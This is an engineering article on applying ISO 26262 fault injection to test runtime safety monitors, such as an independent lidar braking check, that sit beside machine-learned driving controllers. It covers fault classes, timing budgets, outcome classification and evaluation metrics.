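# Using ISO 26262 fault injection to test safety monitors around machine-learned driving functions

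## What ISO 26262 asks of fault injection, and what a safety monitor does

ISO 26262 is the international functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from the general industrial standard IEC 61508 and published the first edition, for passenger cars, in 2011. The second edition, from 2018, covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The standard addresses harm caused by malfunctions, such as a steering computer outputting the wrong angle after a memory fault. It recommends fault injection as one of several test methods. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault into a system, or a model of it, and observe whether the built-in protections respond as they should.

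Carmakers now use machine learning to perceive the road and, in some vehicles, to drive. A learned controller, meaning one such machine-learned component or a chain of them, can make a dangerous mistake even when all its hardware and code work as designed. Developers therefore often pair it with a safety monitor, a separate function that checks the controller or the scene while the car drives and triggers a safe reaction when it detects danger. For example, a neural network might drive a car at 50 km/h using camera images, while a monitor with no learned parts measures distances by lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, and can trigger emergency braking. Fault injection is an established way to test such a monitor against broken hardware and faulty software. It is harder to determine how far fault injection can test the monitor against the network's mistakes, because these can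 occur when nothing has broken.

### Faults, errors and failures

Part 1 of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make some part of the vehicle fail. An error is a value or state that differs from the true or specified one. A failure is the loss of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

Suppose the lidar monitor measures a stopped van at 28 metres and stores the number in binary. The fault is a memory cell stuck at 1, the one for the bit worth 32. The stored distance becomes 60 metres, which is the error. The monitor calculates that there is ample room and does not brake, which is the failure. For a van between 32 and 63 metres away, the same fault does no harm because that bit should be 1 anyway. A fault can therefore be present in a system for a long time before it has any effect. The terms also depend on the level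 of analysis, so a failure of the monitor is a fault when the vehicle is analysed as a whole.

A stuck cell is a permanent fault. Transient faults disappear, as when radiation flips a bit and the next measurement overwrites it. Intermittent faults come and go, often because a component is close to failing. According to *HCCA-SAFE*, a 2026 paper on fault injection for automotive chips, engineers usually model permanent faults as signals stuck at 0 or 1, and transient faults as single flipped bits or brief pulses.

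All of these are random hardware faults. They occur at unpredictable times, but across many units they follow a failure rate that engineers can estimate. Systematic faults have a definite cause in the specification, design or manufacturing process, and every copy of the product has them. For example, a programmer who writes metres where the interface expects feet creates a systematic fault. Software does not wear out, so its own faults are all systematic. According to OneSpin, a vendor of chip verification tools, developers deal with systematic faults through rigorous verification before release, whereas circuitry inside the device has to handle random faults during operation. Developers must then verify that this circuitry catches the vast majority of random faults. They measure this with diagnostic coverage, which is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that the protections detect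 or control.

### Integrity levels, safety mechanisms and time limits

ISO 26262 scales its requirements to the risk. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each on three scales: severity of injury (S1 to S3), probability of exposure to the driving situation (E1 to E4) and controllability, meaning how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (C1 to C3, with C3 the hardest). A grid converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Events below ASIL A fall under ordinary quality management (QM). Rapita Systems, a maker of software verification tools, reproduces a version of the grid in which the result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM.

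A malfunction that leaves the example car heading for a pedestrian at 50 km/h without braking could cause fatal injuries (S3). City driving is an everyday situation (E4), and with nobody watching the road, there is little chance that anyone could avert the collision (C3). The three class numbers add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. Engineers assign the event at least one safety goal, such as "avoid collisions that braking could prevent", and the requirements derived from that goal inherit its ASIL.

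Designers meet those requirements largely through safety mechanisms, the standard's term for technical measures that detect or control faults to keep the vehicle safe. A watchdog timer that restarts a frozen processor is a simple example. A mechanism must detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Under Part 5, on hardware, designers may include a mechanism that controls a fault but misses this time limit, though they may not count it in the hardware safety metrics or use it to justify a lower ASIL elsewhere (ISO, 2018).

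Detection often takes longer than a single diagnostic test, because many mechanisms wait for several bad readings before they react. If a lidar monitor scans ten times a second and waits for one more scan to confirm a bad reading, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres during the wait, leaving that much less distance for braking.

Safety mechanisms can fail too. In what ISO 26262 calls a dual-point failure, one hardware fault affects a safety-related element and a second, independent fault affects the mechanism that should have caught the first. The broken mechanism may cause no visible trouble until the other fault occurs, so its fault can easily go unnoticed in a monitor that seldom has to act. An undetected fault of this kind is called a latent fault. Latent faults have a separate and usually much longer time limit. For ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 lets developers set this limit at up to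 one cycle from power-up to power-down if the safety concept prescribes no value.

### Where the standard calls for fault injection

Under ISO 26262, fault injection is used to assess how effective the safety mechanisms are and to show that developers have implemented the safety requirements correctly. *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application* and *Automating Fault Test Cases Generation and Execution for Automotive Safety Validation* (Amyan, Abboush and colleagues, 2024) describe its role in almost the same terms. In practice, testers need to inject hardware faults because they rarely occur on their own. A fleet might drive for years before a stuck memory cell appeared in the wrong place, but a tester can produce that fault in a second.

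The AUTOSAR paper illustrates the conventional use of fault injection. AUTOSAR is a common software architecture for the control computers in cars. On one such platform, a headlight manager with an ASIL B rating shared a computer with an application that had no safety rating. Partitions in memory and processor time kept the unrated application from disturbing the lights. The researchers derived test cases from safety analyses, such as fault trees, and ran them on a mock-up of the lighting application from the supplier Valeo. Both the faults and the correct response are easy to state in a case like this, but harder to state for a learned controller.

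ISO 26262 arranges development as a V. The left arm runs from vehicle-level requirements down to detailed design, and the right arm runs from tests of small units up to tests of the whole vehicle. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that fault injection is used across these stages. *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis* cites Pintard and colleagues for the point that it has uses on both arms. *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* proposes injecting faults into abstract models during design to find mistakes in the handling of safety requirements, then using the results to choose where to inject faults in the finished implementation.

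On the right arm of the V-model, ISO 26262 lists fault injection as a method for integration tests in Part 4 (system level) and Part 5 (hardware), and for software tests in Part 6. Each part has its own tables, which grade every method at each ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

For software, the grades rise with the ASIL. Parasoft, another maker of testing tools, lists fault injection as recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D, alongside the 2018 clause on software integration. The table from Rapita Systems, which cites the clause on software units, lists it as recommended from A to C and highly recommended only at D. The difference at ASIL C may reflect the two test levels, but Rapita does not name the edition behind its table, so a team working at ASIL C should look up the grade in the 2018 text.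 The system and hardware grades should be checked there too, because the 2018 edition cancelled the 2011 one and previews of the older tables still circulate.

"Recommended" also has a stronger meaning in ISO 26262 than in ordinary use. The standard has two kinds of method table. In tables with consecutively numbered methods, every method marked with a single or double plus at the relevant ASIL applies, and a team that substitutes another must justify the change. In tables with lettered alternatives, such as the software test tables, the team chooses an appropriate combination of methods, favors those with higher grades, and must explain why the selection meets the requirement. An ASIL D project can therefore leave out fault injection, but it must justify the decision in writing.

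Part 11, on semiconductors, covers fault injection in more detail. One clause describes the variables of an injection experiment and its results, and another covers fault injection in simulations of digital components (ISO, 2018). Part 11 is informative only, so it interprets the other parts but adds no requirements. Chips also require the most testing. *HCCA-SAFE* notes that verifying an automotive chip has to cover a much broader range of faults than the radiation studies typical of space electronics, which increases both the number of injections and the time they take.

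*Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) treats fault injection as a complement to formal methods, which specify and verify a system mathematically and which developers mostly apply early in design. Fault injection needs a system, or at least a simulation of one, and can then trace a fault from one subsystem to its effect on the whole vehicle. The paper also notes that developers rarely feed fault injection results back into the formal design.

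Everything so far applies unchanged to the example car's lidar monitor. The monitor is a safety mechanism with a processor, memory and software, and a tester can corrupt any of these and check that it responds as specified.

### Harm without a fault

A neural network can cause harm even when nothing in the car is broken. For example, if a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from behind a van at dusk, the network may give the shape a low score and the car may drive on. No bit has flipped, and the program computes exactly what its trained weights prescribe. The cause is a limit of the design or the trained model, called a functional insufficiency.

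ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it operates as designed. Its vocabulary comes close to covering the dusk scene in a note that an error can arise from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault. But in the 2018 wording a failure requires a fault, and there is no fault in the dusk scene.

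A second standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers this case. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. It applies to conventional software as well as learned components. For example, a radar function that brakes for a metal bridge because its designers set a threshold badly has a functional insufficiency.

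ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in vehicles, mainly machine learning. ISO (2024) published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which is a less mature kind of document than a full standard. It addresses risk from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, so it overlaps with both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A flipped bit in the example network's stored weights is a hardware fault under ISO 26262, and the missed pedestrian falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both, along with errors introduced during training, such as wrong labels in the data. It describes properties that a developer can use to build a safety argument for the AI system, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

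The division matters to a tester because fault injection needs a fault to inject. The tester can flip a bit in one of the network's weights, but can only imitate the network's failure to detect the pedestrian at dusk, for instance by deleting the pedestrian from its list of detected objects. The tester then checks whether the lidar monitor brakes. This test gives good evidence about how the monitor responds to a missed pedestrian, but no evidence about how often the network will miss one.

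Test teams have to work with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 until the third edition, now in preparation, is published. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the Part 11 revision to October 21, 2024, on its *Road vehicles* project page. ISO closed the comment period on a working draft of Part 1 on March 3, 2026, and lists Part 7 at the same stage, with a scope that still excludes nominal performance. ISO's project page for Part 7 gives no publication date. The consultancy Omnex, in its *Automotive Standards Update*, forecasts publication in the second quarter of 2028, and expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026 and a draft international standard a year later. Omnex also lists validating machine learning and assuring safety at runtime among the gaps that the committees still have to address.

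### Three kinds of monitor

IEC 61508, the parent standard, was developed around industrial plant, where a protection system can often be separate from the controls. For example, a control system runs a boiler, and a safety valve opens if the pressure gets too high. ISO (2018) explains in Part 10, its guideline to the series, that this separation is not always possible in cars, because a vehicle's safety depends on the behaviour of the control systems. A safety monitor around a learned controller restores some of this separation, to a degree that depends on what the monitor measures.

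The simplest monitor is a limit check on the controller's outputs. It compares each steering, braking or acceleration command with fixed bounds and blocks or corrects those outside them. Sideways acceleration in a curve equals speed squared divided by the curve's radius, so a bound of 3 m/s² at 50 km/h would rule out any curve with a radius below about 64 metres. The check needs few inputs and little code, and a tester can exercise it fully by feeding it commands on either side of the bound. It offers no protection against the missed pedestrian, because driving straight on at constant speed stays within the bounds.

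An independent-sensor collision check, such as the lidar monitor, measures whether something is in the way without relying on the controller's reasoning. It can calculate the required braking as the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stopped van 28 metres ahead, this is 3.4 m/s². With the corrupted reading of 60 metres, it is 1.6 m/s², so a monitor that intervenes above 3 m/s² would do nothing. Because the check has its own sensor, it may still detect a person in a dark coat whom the camera misses. But it has its own insufficiencies, since heavy rain or spray can scatter the laser pulses, and the software must separate real obstacles from the road surface and from objects beside the lane. A separate sensor also does not guarantee independence. ISO gives the example of two microcontrollers on one 3.3-volt supply, where a single overvoltage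 damages both, and a camera computer and a lidar computer could share a similar weakness.

Other monitors estimate how far the controller's inputs depart from the data on which developers trained the network, which the literature calls out-of-distribution detection. One common design trains a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary road images. A large reconstruction error then suggests an unfamiliar scene, and the car can slow down or hand over control. This can give warning before the controller produces a bad command, but reconstruction error doesn't measure danger. An advertisement on a bus may be new to the network but harmless, while a pedestrian at dusk may resemble thousands of training images and still go undetected. The detector often contains a learned model too, so it can also be wrong when nothing is broken. Engineers can easily inject hardware faults into it, but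 it is much harder to decide whether it should have raised an alarm on a given image, because its requirement is statistical.

### The argument for a simple monitor beside a complex controller

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, makes the best-known argument for this architecture. It starts with how long road tests alone would take. If a million vehicles each drive one hour a day, and one catastrophic computing failure every thousand days is acceptable, the permitted rate is one failure per billion hours. A thousand test vehicles would have to drive day and night for more than a century to cover a billion hours, and several times as long to produce a statistically useful result. Learned components make validation harder still, because the V-model relies on tracing behaviour to written requirements, which developers cannot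 easily do for these components.

Koopman and Wagner propose basing the safety argument on a monitor rather than on the complex autonomy function. One module, which they call the actuator, performs that function, and the monitor shuts it down if its behaviour is unacceptable. Developers can then build the actuator to a low ASIL, provided that the monitor meets a high one and detects every dangerous fault in the actuator. This is a form of ASIL decomposition, ISO's term for dividing a safety requirement between redundant and sufficiently independent elements. The approach helps most when the monitor is much simpler than the actuator, because engineers can then apply established software safety methods to the monitor. Koopman and Wagner also propose fault injection as a more efficient way to test rare situations than waiting for them on the road. In this design, that means making the actuator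 misbehave to see whether the monitor intervenes, and breaking the monitor to see whether anything reports the failure.

The argument is sound as far as its conditions hold, and the hard condition to meet is that the monitor must detect every dangerous fault. A limit check is simple enough to verify thoroughly, but it does not detect when the network misses a pedestrian. A monitor that could judge every traffic situation would need perception nearly as capable as the network's, and would lose the simplicity that justified the design. The lidar check is between these extremes. It protects against collisions with solid objects ahead, but does not help when the network runs a red light at an empty junction.

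Shutting down the driving function is also unsafe when a car is in moving traffic with no attentive driver. Koopman and Wagner therefore discuss combining several monitored pairs, so that if one shuts down, another can take over and bring the car to a safe stop. The example car reacts with emergency braking, which protects the pedestrian ahead but endangers anyone following close behind if the alarm is false.

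## Stating what the monitor must catch, how fast, and what counts as a pass

A safety goal such as "avoid collisions that braking could prevent" is too general to test. Before injecting any faults, engineers have to decide which obstacles the monitor must react to, how quickly, and how to score a run in which the car brakes but still touches the van. If they wait, the results could influence those decisions. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), an evaluation should establish that the monitor never lets the system reach a safety-critical state, keeps the system available for its normal work, and runs within the limits of the on-board hardware. The lidar monitor in the example car therefore has to brake when necessary and not intervene otherwise, while running on the processor that the car will carry.

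### Which errors the monitor must catch

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways an object detector can go wrong: it can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class or get the size wrong. A collision monitor does not need to catch all of these. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design very close to the example car, in which a non-learned lidar algorithm looks for obstacles and brakes if the learned detector has missed one in the car's path. The paper shows that the car can avoid a collision without knowing what the obstacle is, because it has to stay out of any occupied space. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath. The monitor therefore has to get right only whether something is there and how far away it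 is.

Bansal and colleagues chose missed obstacles because this error recurs in the four fatal crashes they reviewed that had published investigation reports. In one, the perception system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Because the requirement covers only missed obstacles, the lidar monitor will do nothing if the network brakes hard for an object that does not exist, so the developers need another measure for that hazard.

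Even a requirement only to detect that something is there needs a tolerance. When Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on recorded street scenes, they counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of it and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% of the distance. At 25 metres that allows an error of 1.35 metres, about as far as a car travels in a tenth of a second at 50 km/h. An automatic check passed 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the obstacles. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers reclassified all 163 failures as passes after seeing the results. A test plan should state in advance who may reclassify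 a result and on what grounds.

For the example car, a testable version of the safety goal could read: At up to 50 km/h on a dry, level road, if a stationary object at least one metre tall is in the car's path and the learned controller stops responding to it while it is at least 25 metres away, the monitor shall start emergency braking early enough for the car to stop without contact. A number can then replace "early enough".

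### Splitting the available time

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and 8 m/s², that is 12.1 metres. If the controller loses track of a stopped van 25 metres ahead, the car can travel the remaining 12.9 metres at 50 km/h before braking must take hold, which gives it 0.93 seconds. The brakes need about 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, so the monitor has 0.63 seconds to detect the problem and send its command.

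| Phase | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, at full speed | 8.8 m | 0.63 s |
| Brake build-up | 4.2 m | 0.30 s |
| Full braking to standstill | 12.1 m | 1.74 s |
| Total | 25.0 m (rounded) | 2.67 s |

The calculation includes no deceleration while the brake pressure builds. If deceleration instead rises steadily over those 0.3 seconds, the car stops about two metres earlier. That margin is useful, but it should not be used to justify a slower monitor.

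At ten scans a second, 0.63 seconds is enough for six lidar frames. But if the network stops detecting the van just after a scan, only 30 milliseconds remain to process the sixth frame. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, obstacle detection took 7 milliseconds on average and 38 in the worst case, and the modules that decide whether to brake took up to 10 more. Those worst-case times total more than 30 milliseconds, so the example monitor could safely rely on only five frames. The requirement has to use the worst-case processing time because a monitor that meets the deadline on average can still miss it in some runs.

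ISO 26262 calls the time needed to notice a fault the fault detection time interval, and the time from there to a safe state the fault reaction time interval. Their sum must fit within the FTTI, which assumes that no safety mechanism acts. This comparison can wrongly fail a monitor that triggers emergency braking, because braking also delays when the car would reach the obstacle. In the example, the car would hit the van after 1.8 seconds without a monitor. With a monitor that uses its whole budget, the car stops just short of the van after 2.67 seconds. The test should therefore check that braking starts within 0.93 seconds of the loss, the latest start that still prevents the collision.

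Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) write in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but usually rely on judgement to say when the hazardous event begins and the interval ends. In the example, the hazardous event could begin at the impact or when the impact becomes unavoidable, which happens in just over half the time. Jones and colleagues propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers set a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, inject the fault, and time how long the score takes to cross the threshold. The shortest time found for each hazard becomes its FTTI. This makes the measurement repeatable, although engineers still have to choose the thresholds.

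### One worst-case interval, derived by simulation

ISO 26262 tells developers to identify the FTTI and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how, as *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out. For a conventional control unit, this is manageable. *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020), from the steering maker JTEKT, starts from two safety goals: the car must not leave its lane because automatic steering stops, or because the system steers when it should not. The steering motor has a maximum torque, the car a maximum speed and the lane a fixed width, so engineers can use the worst value of each to calculate one interval that covers every situation in the design.

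They can do this in simulation before any hardware exists. In a 2017 conference paper, *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues studied the lateral control of a small city car, the function that keeps it on its planned path. The simulated car took a curve at an intersection at up to 45 km/h. The researchers inserted extra blocks, called saboteurs, into the software model to corrupt either the satellite position signal or the steering command. They compared each faulty run with a reference run, the same test without the fault.

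A run failed if the car strayed more than 0.655 metres from its path or if the steering reached its limit. The distance is half the difference between the widths of the lane (2.5 metres) and the car (1.19 metres). By varying how long the faults lasted, the researchers obtained FTTIs of 645 milliseconds for the steering output and 625 milliseconds for the position signal. The car remained controllable when the position signal failed completely for up to 177 milliseconds.

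*Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicle Functions by Simulation-based Fault Injection* (2017), from the same group, separates the two kinds of time limit more clearly. When the steering stuck at its extreme position, the hazard arose after 196 milliseconds, but the system had to deal with the fault within 70 milliseconds. For the trajectory controller, which calculates the steering correction, the limits were 400 and 240 milliseconds. The difference is the time the car needs to recover, just as the example car needs time to brake. The group concluded from these numbers that the steering needed a redundant backup, while for the other functions it might be enough to reduce performance gradually and hand over to the driver.

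These figures depend on the set-up. Another paper by the group, *Early Safety Assessment of Automotive Systems Using Sabotage Simulation-Based Fault Injection Framework* (2017), gives 250 and 114 milliseconds for the trajectory controller, although the speed and the permitted deviation of 0.8 metres are the same. The steering FTTI of 196 milliseconds in these two papers is also less than a third of the 645 milliseconds in the first, even though the first used a stricter limit on deviation. The type of fault and the point on the curve where it occurs evidently have a large effect. The group triggered faults at many points on the curve to find the worst ones, and left comparison with real vehicles to future work.

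### Why the interval depends on the scene

The method carries over to a learned controller, since a tester can delete the van from the network's object list and find the latest moment at which braking still helps. However, the time limit is no longer a single number, because it depends on the driving situation. With the van 25 metres ahead on a dry road, braking must begin within 0.93 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the limit falls to 0.06 seconds, which is less time than the brakes need to build up force. If the road is dry and the van is moving away at a steady 30 km/h, the limit rises to 4.2 seconds. The gap to the van when the fault is injected changes the limit just as much.

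Taking the shortest interval over all situations, as engineers do for a conventional unit, would give zero. There is always some scene in which a person steps out too close for any car to stop. A requirement for this kind of monitor should therefore state the conditions under which it applies, and give the time limit as a formula:

latest detection time = (d − v²/(2a)) / v − brake build-up time

Here d is the distance to a stationary obstacle when the controller loses it. Bansal and colleagues turn the relation round. They fix the distance D within which the car must stop and the longest delay L before braking, and then calculate the highest speed at which the monitor can still guarantee a stop:

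v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

If the example monitor reliably detects obstacles at 25 metres and the brakes take hold within half a second, the guarantee holds up to 16.4 m/s, or 59 km/h. The developers again have a fixed limit, expressed as a speed, but it applies only to stationary or receding obstacles that the lidar can see at the assumed distance.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues obtained a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The sensor had a nominal range of 100 metres, but the algorithm could guarantee detection of the back of a car only at much shorter distances. They assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, although their measured worst cases add up to 48 milliseconds. The longer delay lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s, but the error would be more serious in a real car whose brakes add several tenths of a second to the delay.

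### Sorting the outcomes of a run

On the road, a monitor has no independent record of whether the van is there. Cheng and colleagues identify this missing ground truth as a basic difficulty of monitoring perception. A simulator contains the true position of every object, so a tester can classify each run by what actually happened.

The classification requires three runs of the same scene: the reference run, a run with the fault injected and the monitor off, and a run with the fault injected and the monitor on. The second run shows whether the fault creates a demand, a situation where the learned controller would cause harm unless the monitor acts. Without it, the tester cannot tell a successful intervention from an unnecessary one.

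| Outcome | With monitor off | With monitor on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No harm | No intervention, no harm | The network loses the van for two frames, then brakes normally |
| Caught in time | Collision | The car stops | Braking takes hold after 0.8 s and the car stops 1.8 m short |
| Caught too late | Collision | The car brakes but still collides | Braking takes hold after 1.2 s and the car hits the van at 28 km/h |
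| Missed | Collision | No intervention | Spray hides the van from the lidar |
| False alarm | No harm | Unnecessary braking, no harm | The monitor brakes for steam from a manhole |
| Harm caused by the intervention | Either | Braking creates a new accident | A car 15 m behind cannot stop in time |

In the last example, both cars travel at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, but the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The following car covers 21 metres in that time and then runs into the one ahead. If the intervention also saved a pedestrian, the run still belongs in this class, and the tester should record both consequences.

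A late intervention can also reduce harm, since hitting the van at 28 km/h instead of 50 km/h removes more than two thirds of the impact energy. The run still fails a requirement to stop without contact, but the results should include the impact speed because it distinguishes a monitor that needs slightly faster processing from one that never detected the van.

No monitor can prevent every collision, so Bansal and colleagues added a best-case comparison in which the car brakes from the first instant. They drove a simulated car towards a stationary vehicle from ten distances and at eight speeds, and repeated each combination ten times. They tested the learned system alone, immediate braking, and the monitored system with obstacles deleted from the learned detector's output, for a total of 2,400 runs. At speeds below the calculated limit of 17.71 m/s, the monitored system had the same outcomes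 as immediate braking. Above the limit, it had more collisions. For their detailed comparison, they used the worst result from each set of ten repetitions, which is sensible when the requirement permits no contact.

### Measures for monitors of learned components

Counting outcomes leads to a score for the whole test. The most direct one is monitor coverage, the share of demands on which the monitor prevents the harm. Used alone, it rewards a monitor that brakes all the time. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that also account for the price of intervening. Each compares average scores for safety or for progress with the task:

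- Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- Availability Cost = task progress without the monitor − task progress with it

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard that the learned component would create on its own. If each run counts as either harmful or harmless, all three metrics are counts divided by the number of runs n: harms prevented for Safety Gain, harms not prevented for Residual Hazard, and false alarms for Availability Cost. Monitor coverage is then Safety Gain divided by the sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard.

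In its general form, Safety Gain can be negative if interventions do more harm than good. The simple version counts prevented harms, so it can never fall below zero, and a tester who uses it has to report accidents caused by braking separately.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a camera-based pedestrian detector and a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different image disturbances, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers scored the experiment both by errors detected and by accidents prevented.

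| Scored by | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Under the first method, the monitor caught three quarters of the detector's errors with little loss of availability. Under the second, it prevented half of the accidents but removed 80% of the car's driving time. The loss was so large because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, however brief the problem, so the 80% includes time lost after justified stops. Only about eight of the 53 runs involved an accident, which is too few to support a precise percentage without confidence bounds. The simulated car also stopped instantly, whereas a real one would need 12 metres to stop, so the monitor would probably have prevented fewer accidents on a road.

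A monitor can correctly detect an error without preventing harm. The lidar monitor may notice that the network has missed the van, but too late to prevent a collision, or it may notice that the network has missed a person standing safely on the pavement, where no action is needed. A monitor can also prevent a collision by mistake. Bansal and colleagues report that at speeds above their guaranteed limit, false detections sometimes made the car brake early, which left more room to avoid the real obstacle. A score based only on collisions would count those false detections in the monitor's favour.

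Guerin and colleagues found the same contrast in a drone that had to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor's Safety Gain was 0.805 when they scored it by unsafe sites rejected, but 0.108 when they scored it by where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good site could leave the drone with no better option than opening its parachute on the spot. Emergency braking in front of a close-following lorry raises the same problem.

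None of the three measures shows how much time an alarm leaves. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds a measure called Alarm-To-Collision, the time between the first alarm and the collision, and reports an average of 4.72 seconds for its proposed method. The example car needs the alarm about 1.2 seconds before it would reach the van at constant speed, so that average would be ample. But an average can hide a few alarms that came too late, so a test report should also give the shortest time.

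### Trading missed demands for false alarms

Most monitors have a threshold that sets how much evidence they need before acting. The lidar monitor intervenes when the required deceleration exceeds its threshold, so a lower threshold makes it stricter. At 50 km/h, a threshold of 5 m/s² triggers it 19 metres from a stationary van, and a threshold of 3 m/s² triggers it at 32 metres. The car must send its braking command by 16 metres, which leaves time for two more lidar frames to confirm the reading at the higher threshold and eleven at the lower.

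An early trigger also gives the learned controller less opportunity to brake by itself. If the controller normally waits to brake until the required deceleration reaches 3.5 m/s², a monitor that triggers at 3 m/s² will interrupt it on every approach to a queue of traffic. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 runs, 200 of which contain a demand, to show how the measures change.

| Threshold | Harms prevented | Harms not prevented | False alarms | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
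|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 150 | 50 | 8 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.008 |
| 4 m/s² | 180 | 20 | 40 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 3 m/s² | 194 | 6 | 160 | 0.194 | 0.006 | 0.160 |

Raising monitor coverage from 75% to 90% prevents 30 more collisions and adds 32 false alarms. Raising it again to 97% prevents only 14 more collisions and adds another 120 false alarms. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how often unnecessary braking injures someone, which these measures do not include.

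Measured results can be much less favourable. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the three measures to a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. A monitor of the network's internal values had a Safety Gain of 0.040 and an Availability Cost of 0.066. Adding a check of the aircraft's position and attitude and another for unusual images raised the Safety Gain to 0.097 and the Availability Cost to 0.311. The combination caught roughly half of the errors but rejected almost 40% of the images the network had handled correctly. The researchers judged this availability too low for deployment. They scored single images, so the study does not show how many dangerous landings the monitors would have prevented.

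In their tests with degraded images, the check for unusual images caught every error under mild random noise, with a Safety Gain of 0.319 and no Residual Hazard. But its Availability Cost was 0.679, which means it rejected practically every image, so catching every error showed only that it had recognised the noise.

Waiting for confirmation is another way to reduce false alarms, and it uses up the time budget. A monitor that scans ten times a second performs 36,000 scans an hour. If one scan in a thousand falsely shows an obstacle and the monitor acts at once, it will brake without cause 36 times an hour. If it waits for two false readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about once in 28 hours. In practice the gain is smaller, because a cloud of spray or a reflective sign that causes a false reading in one scan is likely to cause another in the next.

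Even one false alarm in 28 hours may be too many. In the invented test, one run in five contained a demand, but on the road demands should be rare. If the network creates a demand once every 10,000 hours, the monitor will brake unnecessarily about 360 times for each time it is needed. An Availability Cost calculated from the test runs would not show this, because it depends on the mix of scenes the tester chose. The requirement should therefore limit false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, and the developers have to check that limit on long drives without injected faults.

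## Listing the faults to inject into the learned controller and its sensors

Testing the lidar monitor requires demands, situations in which it must act, and a tester can create these by deliberately making the camera network or its sensors go wrong. Each entry on the fault list needs to state clearly how to inject the fault and what real event it represents. Most of the entries come from ISO 26262's fault classes, but those classes don't include an intact network that fails to detect a pedestrian. Faults inside the monitor need a separate list.

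### Hardware faults in processors and accelerators

The neural network runs on ordinary silicon, often on an accelerator built for the multiplications and additions that make up most of its work. The standard's permanent, intermittent and transient fault classes apply to this hardware unchanged. A tester can hold a signal at 0 or 1 while the circuit runs in an emulator, or invert a bit once in a register or in memory.

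The effect of flipping a bit in one of a network's weights, the numbers it learns during training, depends heavily on which bit changes. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping its lowest bit changes it by 0.00000006, but flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can swamp every other number in the calculation. Many accelerators use 8-bit integers instead, where one flip shifts a weight by at most half its range. A tester should therefore inject faults into the version of the network that the car will run, because a 32-bit copy on a workstation reacts differently to bit flips.

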